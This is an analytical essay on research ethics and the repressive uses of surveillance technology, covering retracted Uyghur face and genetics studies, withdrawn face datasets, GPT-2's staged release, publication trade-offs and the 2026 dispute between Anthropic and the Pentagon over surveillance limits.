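By the end of 2019 the Chinese government had forced more than a million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the far west of the country, into internment camps, according to Undark's *Science and Surveillance* (2019). Chinese companies were offering, in government contracts, to recognise Uyghur and Tibetan faces. Academic researchers were working on the same task. "Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition", published in a journal owned by the American publisher Wiley, dealt with Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean faces.

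Geneticists described their aims in the ordinary terms of their field. One team, publishing in *Human Genetics*, used DNA samples from across China to assess variation within and among ethnic groups, according to The Intercept (2021). Another analysed blood from 120 Tibetans in Lhasa. Neither team mentioned the police in describing its aims, but several researchers behind the retracted genetics papers had links to China's public security authorities, according to Taipei Times (2024). Journalists had already described a possible use. Undark cites a New York Times report on attempts to predict a face from DNA, which might one day let the government put the resulting images into its surveillance systems and track dissidents.

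Yves Moreau, an engineering professor at the University of Leuven in Belgium who works on DNA analysis, has pressed publishers to withdraw such papers since 2019. He argues that nobody living under that degree of coercion can freely consent to give blood to researchers linked to the police. He also thinks journals should deny scientists academic credit for research that is part of a system of oppression, even if the subjects signed consent forms.

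Publishers have mostly acted on concerns about consent. Springer Nature retracted the *Human Genetics* paper in December 2021 because of doubts about informed consent, after retracting two others for similar reasons that year. PLOS ONE withdrew a study of Tibetan DNA three months after Moreau complained, because the authors' documents did not establish whether the consent was authentic or whether an ethics committee had approved the work, according to Pesquisa FAPESP. In February 2024 a Wiley genetics journal retracted 18 papers (California Insider, *Due to Ethics Concerns, US Journal Retracts 18 Genetics Studies*), almost three years after Moreau had written to its editor. One was the Lhasa study, which had reported written consent from all participants and approval from Fudan University. According to The Independent, the editors found that the consent documents did not match the research,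 and more than 50 papers in other journals were reportedly still under investigation.

*PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards*, published by IPVM, which covers the surveillance industry, reports that the engineering society IEEE retracted one face-recognition study based on the Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean faces. IEEE said it did so because the database no longer existed and the researchers had not answered when asked about consent. Wiley defended its own face-recognition article. It acknowledged the persecution of the Uyghurs but said the article was "about a specific technology and not an application of that technology". The Prindle Institute's *AI and Pure Science* traces this distinction to the old division between pure and applied science.

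Wiley's distinction may suit a general-purpose method, but it is weak for a program that labels a face as Uyghur, because police looking for Uyghurs need exactly that label. The researchers chose the groups and built the classifier, so they could easily have foreseen this use.

Checking for consent is also a poor substitute for asking how the work will be used. If a team in Beijing had photographed 300 willing, well-paid volunteers and kept every signed form, editors would have had no ground for a retraction, and the software would have worked just as well on the millions of people nobody had asked. Consent rules, like university review boards, protect the people in the dataset. Editors rely on these rules because they can check a form, whereas to judge future uses they would need to know what a security ministry was planning.

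A study can name an ethics committee that approved it and still lack appropriate approval, so an editor who checks only for a committee's name can miss the problem. Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Unethical studies on Chinese minority groups are being retracted* describes a public-health study that an ethics committee at a university in Xinjiang had approved. The university is reportedly run by the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state organisation under foreign sanctions. After a researcher pointed this out, the journal that published the study retracted it in August 2023 on the ground that it lacked appropriate approval.

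Publishers have resisted blanket bans on research from particular countries. One saw no merit in such a ban and preferred to judge each paper separately, according to South China Morning Post's *China's genetic profiling research faces pushback from academic journals over ethics concerns*. A ban would also shut out Chinese scholars with no ties to the police, including those from the minorities concerned. But judging papers case by case depends on someone complaining, and in genetic profiling one Belgian professor made many of the complaints.

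Retraction does not stop people from using a method. The police scientists who helped write the papers kept their samples and skills. They lost a publication, which may matter more to an academic co-author abroad than to an officer in Lhasa. Coda Story reports that Curtin University in Australia announced a review of how it approves research after journalists revealed that one of its associate professors had worked on recognising Chinese minorities.

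### Face datasets that outlived their withdrawal

Authors can also withdraw data themselves. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M held about ten million photographs of some 100,000 people, collected from the web. DukeMTMC, from Duke University, contained video of more than 2,000 people walking around its campus, and researchers used it to train programs to follow someone from one camera to the next. The investigators Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace found that users of the two collections included Chinese surveillance companies such as SenseTime and Megvii. The creators took both down in 2019.

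MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC were withdrawn in 2019, but their creators did not tell other researchers to stop using the data. Microsoft told a reporter that the research challenge was over. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the university's review-board rules, but not in an official notice attached to the data. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship*, examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited these two datasets, a third, Labeled Faces in the Wild, or datasets and models derived from them. In a sample of a fifth of the papers, researchers used DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times in 2020, and MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times. If the other papers resembled the sample, the totals for that year would be roughly 365 and 270.

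Copies explain part of this. MS-Celeb-1M remained on two file-sharing and archive sites, and researchers had also built on the originals. Peng and colleagues found 41 derivatives of the three collections, 21 of which made a new application possible. One added face masks to the pictures in Labeled Faces in the Wild so that others could train programs to recognise people who wear them, much as Singh's disguised-face paper had tried to do. Another, cropped from DukeMTMC for recognising the same person on different cameras, became much more popular than the original. Its makers could probably produce it automatically from the existing labels.

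The terms attached to the data gave little protection. The original licence for MS-Celeb-1M allowed only non-commercial research, but of 21 online repositories that offered face-recognition models trained on it, only three passed on that restriction. Peng and colleagues point out that government use does not count as commercial and may be more worrying. A clause that many researchers probably regarded as a safeguard would therefore not have stopped an interior ministry from using the data. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) argues that dataset creators cannot enforce such terms once other people hold the files.

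Some evidence suggests that use of MS-Celeb-1M declined. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports that a December 2022 search found only four projects still using it. But the researchers searched for the dataset by name, so they would have missed any project that named only a derivative.

Labeled Faces in the Wild shows how a danger can become easier to foresee after a dataset's release. When its creators published it in 2007, face recognition worked too badly outside the laboratory for anyone to sell a product based on it. Companies later advertised their scores on the dataset, and in 2019 its website gained a disclaimer that good results did not make an algorithm fit for commercial use. A researcher who reasonably foresaw no police use in 2007 had much less excuse for missing it by 2015, and could still have changed the terms of use or warned users.

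Withdrawing a dataset makes it harder for critics to examine. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit that found pornography and racist stereotypes in a huge public collection of captioned images, argues that closing datasets after audits like this one is "often a step backwards". The auditors could inspect the collection only because its makers had published it, while large companies keep comparable data to themselves. Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, whom Peng and colleagues quote, add that others need to be able to study a dataset if systems in daily life were built on it. Both points support giving auditors controlled access rather than deleting the data or offering a public download, though the creators can do this only while they still hold the data.

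### Refusing to take part

Researchers have also tried to keep certain work from being done. In May 2020 Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced software that its developers said could predict from a photograph of a face whether someone was likely to be a criminal. They wanted to help the police and said the software had no racial bias. More than 2,000 researchers and others signed a letter asking Springer Nature not to publish the paper and asking all publishers to reject similar work. They argued that no such program could be neutral, because its examples of "criminals" are the people whom police and courts chose to arrest and convict. Springer replied that it had already rejected the paper after peer review.

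Here the developers had named the user and the purpose, so they had clearly foreseen police use. They disagreed with the signatories about whether it would be unjust. A prompt or checklist would not have changed their minds, but a rejection could at least deny them a respectable publication. The Living Library's *Facial-recognition research needs an ethical reckoning* groups the protest with the anger over the Uyghur papers, as part of a wider argument that scientists should not do some kinds of research.

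That same summer, a group of mathematicians went further than objecting to one paper and asked colleagues to stop all work with American police forces. Their letter named predictive policing and PredPol. The boycott probably had little direct effect, since the company went on selling forecasts for three more years. The people who sign such letters seldom do this work themselves, and a company can hire someone else to maintain a published formula.

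A boycott is more effective when the people refusing control something others need. Several scientists on the board of a journal resigned over its handling of Chinese genetics papers, according to the South China Morning Post, and an editor cannot easily ignore the loss of reviewers. Refusing to collaborate also works best early, when only a few specialists understand a method. Collingridge's dilemma applies here too, because that is when they know least about its uses.

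### GPT-2 and staged release

Withholding work before anyone has copied it avoids many of these problems. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that writes text in reply to a short opening. It published only a small version and withheld the weights of the larger ones, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news, product reviews and comments. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. Under a policy called staged release, OpenAI released larger versions over the following months so that it and others could watch for abuse before each step.

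OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November 2019 and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The forecast misuse therefore exceeded what anyone had observed. In the first section's table of cases, GPT-2 is either a false alarm or a warning that worked, and its history provides some evidence of which, which is rare. Two master's students at Brown University had already rebuilt the model and published their version, partly to show how easily a criminal could do so, and no visible wave of fake text followed. This suggests that the delay prevented little. The evidence is limited, because readers can rarely tell that a machine wrote a stranger's product review.

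The general forecast was reasonable but early. By October 2025 OpenAI had reported and disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules, some of which ran covert influence campaigns, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Those networks used far stronger models than GPT-2. A warning needs to include a date and a capability so that readers can tell whether it predicts harm from the current model or from its successors.

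### When publishing helps the police more than the protester

The students' main argument came from computer security, where people who discover a flaw in a program usually tell its developer first and the public soon after. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether this practice suits AI. They weigh how much publishing research helps people who want to cause harm against how much it helps people who want to prevent it.

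How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. It helps most those who are capable enough to use the result but not to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". For defenders, the effect depends on whether a remedy exists and how easily it can spread. A programmer can write a fix for a software flaw in weeks and send it to every user overnight. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a flaw in master-key systems that a researcher published in 2003, which building owners could remove only by changing how their locks worked, one building at a time.

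Shevlane and Dafoe list face recognition that targets vulnerable groups among the misuses of AI research, but they work out their argument mostly for fake text and voices. In repressive uses, the attacker is a police force or security service and the defender is the person it watches. That person cannot fix the weakness by installing an update, as a software user can. They can wear a mask, but masks may be illegal and researchers are learning to see through them. They can also leave their phone at home or stay away from the demonstration, but staying away is what a repressive government wants.

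Suppose 100 police forces want to follow protesters from camera to camera. Ten have engineers who could invent a method, another 15 could rebuild one from a published paper, and another 45 could run finished code. The remaining 30 could do none of these.

| What the researchers publish | Forces able to use the method | Added by publication |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0 |
| The paper | 25 | 15 |
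| The paper and the code | 70 | 60 |

Withholding only the code would leave 45 forces without the method. So withholding can matter even though the most capable states will have the method regardless, as the researchers in Stanford's ethics review argued about their own work on overhead images. Shevlane and Dafoe make the same point about state propaganda. Anyone assessing the danger should count all possible wrongdoers, including those with less talent and computing power.

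The example leaves out companies. A firm with good engineers can read the paper, build a product and sell it to all 100 forces, including the 30 that cannot run code themselves. Police forces that bought PredPol did not need to understand the earthquake statistics behind it. Where such firms exist, withholding the code delays them by the few weeks or months they need to write their own, so it achieves much less than the table shows.

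Researchers often add that a rival group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think authors should set this argument aside and ask which decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". If five groups can each publish the method, each can truthfully say that withholding it alone would change nothing, but if all five withheld it, 60 forces would not have it. This rule is more attractive for a profession than for a doctoral student who would give up a publication while the other four groups published.

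Openness also helps critics more than the example suggests. Lum and Isaac could test PredPol's method only because the company's founders had published the algorithm. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that publication lets outsiders see what laboratories are doing, and their assessment leaves out benefits such as scientific progress and civilian control of research. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, so the decision depends on the paper. Openness is plainly better for a method of auditing a police system, but protesters gain almost nothing from having a copy of code that recognises masked faces.

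### Terms of use for models

A company that runs a model on its own computers can see what people ask for and shut them out, which the creators of MS-Celeb-1M could not do. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (February 2025) describes a group of banned accounts, probably Chinese, whose users had asked ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a tool that monitored social media, correct the tool's code and research political figures. The pitches claimed that the tool looked for calls to protest about human rights in China and passed what it found to Chinese embassies and to agents who watched demonstrations in Western countries. OpenAI knew this from the users' own descriptions, which they may have exaggerated to sell the tool.

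If the claims were true, this was a repressive use as this report defines it, and the company had already forbidden it. But the surveillance tool ran on other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) refers to a second American laboratory whose models the operators had used or tried to use. The ban ended the operators' access to an assistant that wrote brochures and fixed bugs, but it did not stop the surveillance tool. A year later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) noted that such operators may switch between several models at different stages of their work. If anyone can download one of those models, its developer cannot cut off access by closing an account.

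Detection was also unusually easy because the users had explained what they were selling. Without that explanation, a request to sort 10,000 posts by topic and city might have come from a market-research firm, a newspaper or a secret police force.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company's terms of use are hardest to enforce against the state that protects it. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. The contract terms forbade using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Department of Defense asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

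Anthropic's chief executive gave the reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a powerful model could automatically assemble them into a picture of each person's life, across the whole population. Two civil-liberties groups later made a similar case to the court about the data that the department and other agencies collect (ACLU and CDT, 2026).

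This comes closer to anticipating repressive uses of one's own work than almost anything in the conference statements. Amodei named the user, the data and the method, though not which Americans the government would target or why. The limit also did not protect dissidents in other countries, because Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence work.

Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, found in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the restriction on the department's use of the model was "a purely contractual limit". She noted that Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or directly see how the department used the model. The version built for national security customers scored requests for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores.

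On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or spy on military systems. Amodei called the threats contradictory because Hegseth had also suggested forcing Anthropic to supply the model on the grounds that it was essential to national security.

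Within a day of the deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement, which allowed use for "all lawful purposes" and relied on existing law to exclude mass domestic surveillance. After critics, including some covered by The Intercept (2026), called the terms vague, OpenAI added wording to *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) on 2 March. Under the new wording, the department would not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also kept the model on its own cloud servers, ran its own safety filters and involved staff with security clearance, which it said would let it verify that the department kept to the limits.

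OpenAI's arrangement is better designed for enforcement than a written promise, but its wording is looser than it looks. An agency that collects Americans' data while looking for foreigners could say it did so unintentionally. Nobody outside the two parties can see whether the filters catch anything in classified work. TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people* quotes Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying that the first version had "left legitimate questions unanswered" and that the world should not have to rely on trust in AI laboratories or intelligence agencies.

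Courts have since disagreed about what the government may do to a company that refuses. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other model of its kind. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. This puts developers in a difficult position, because they would need to be able to stop a model to enforce a limit on surveillance.

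The record does not show that the department planned to use Claude to watch Americans. OpenAI wrote that the department regarded mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no such plans. Any such surveillance would probably be secret. The dispute shows that a developer can foresee a use, refuse it at great expense and still fail to keep the customer from finding another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives in February that he had many other vendors.

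### Who should set the limits

Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that military authority belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to WFMD. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, also thinks companies should not decide. In *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), it objects that a few powerful people decide in closed negotiations how exposed Americans are to surveillance, and blames Congress for leaving the public dependent on the "whims of private companies".

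Blanche and the foundation draw opposite conclusions because they differ over whether present law is good enough. "Any lawful use" protects people only as far as the law does, and Amodei complained that the law permits the data purchases that make mass surveillance possible. If Congress required a warrant for those purchases, the company's clause would matter much less, and the requirement would also bind its competitors. A statute would not help people in countries whose governments write the law to suit the police. For them, a foreign company's terms may be the only rule that anyone outside the government can enforce, and the company can change those terms at any time.

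Even in the United States the company's position is unsettled. According to EFF, Lin's ruling left open whether a developer's choice of permitted uses is itself protected speech. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to do so, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.
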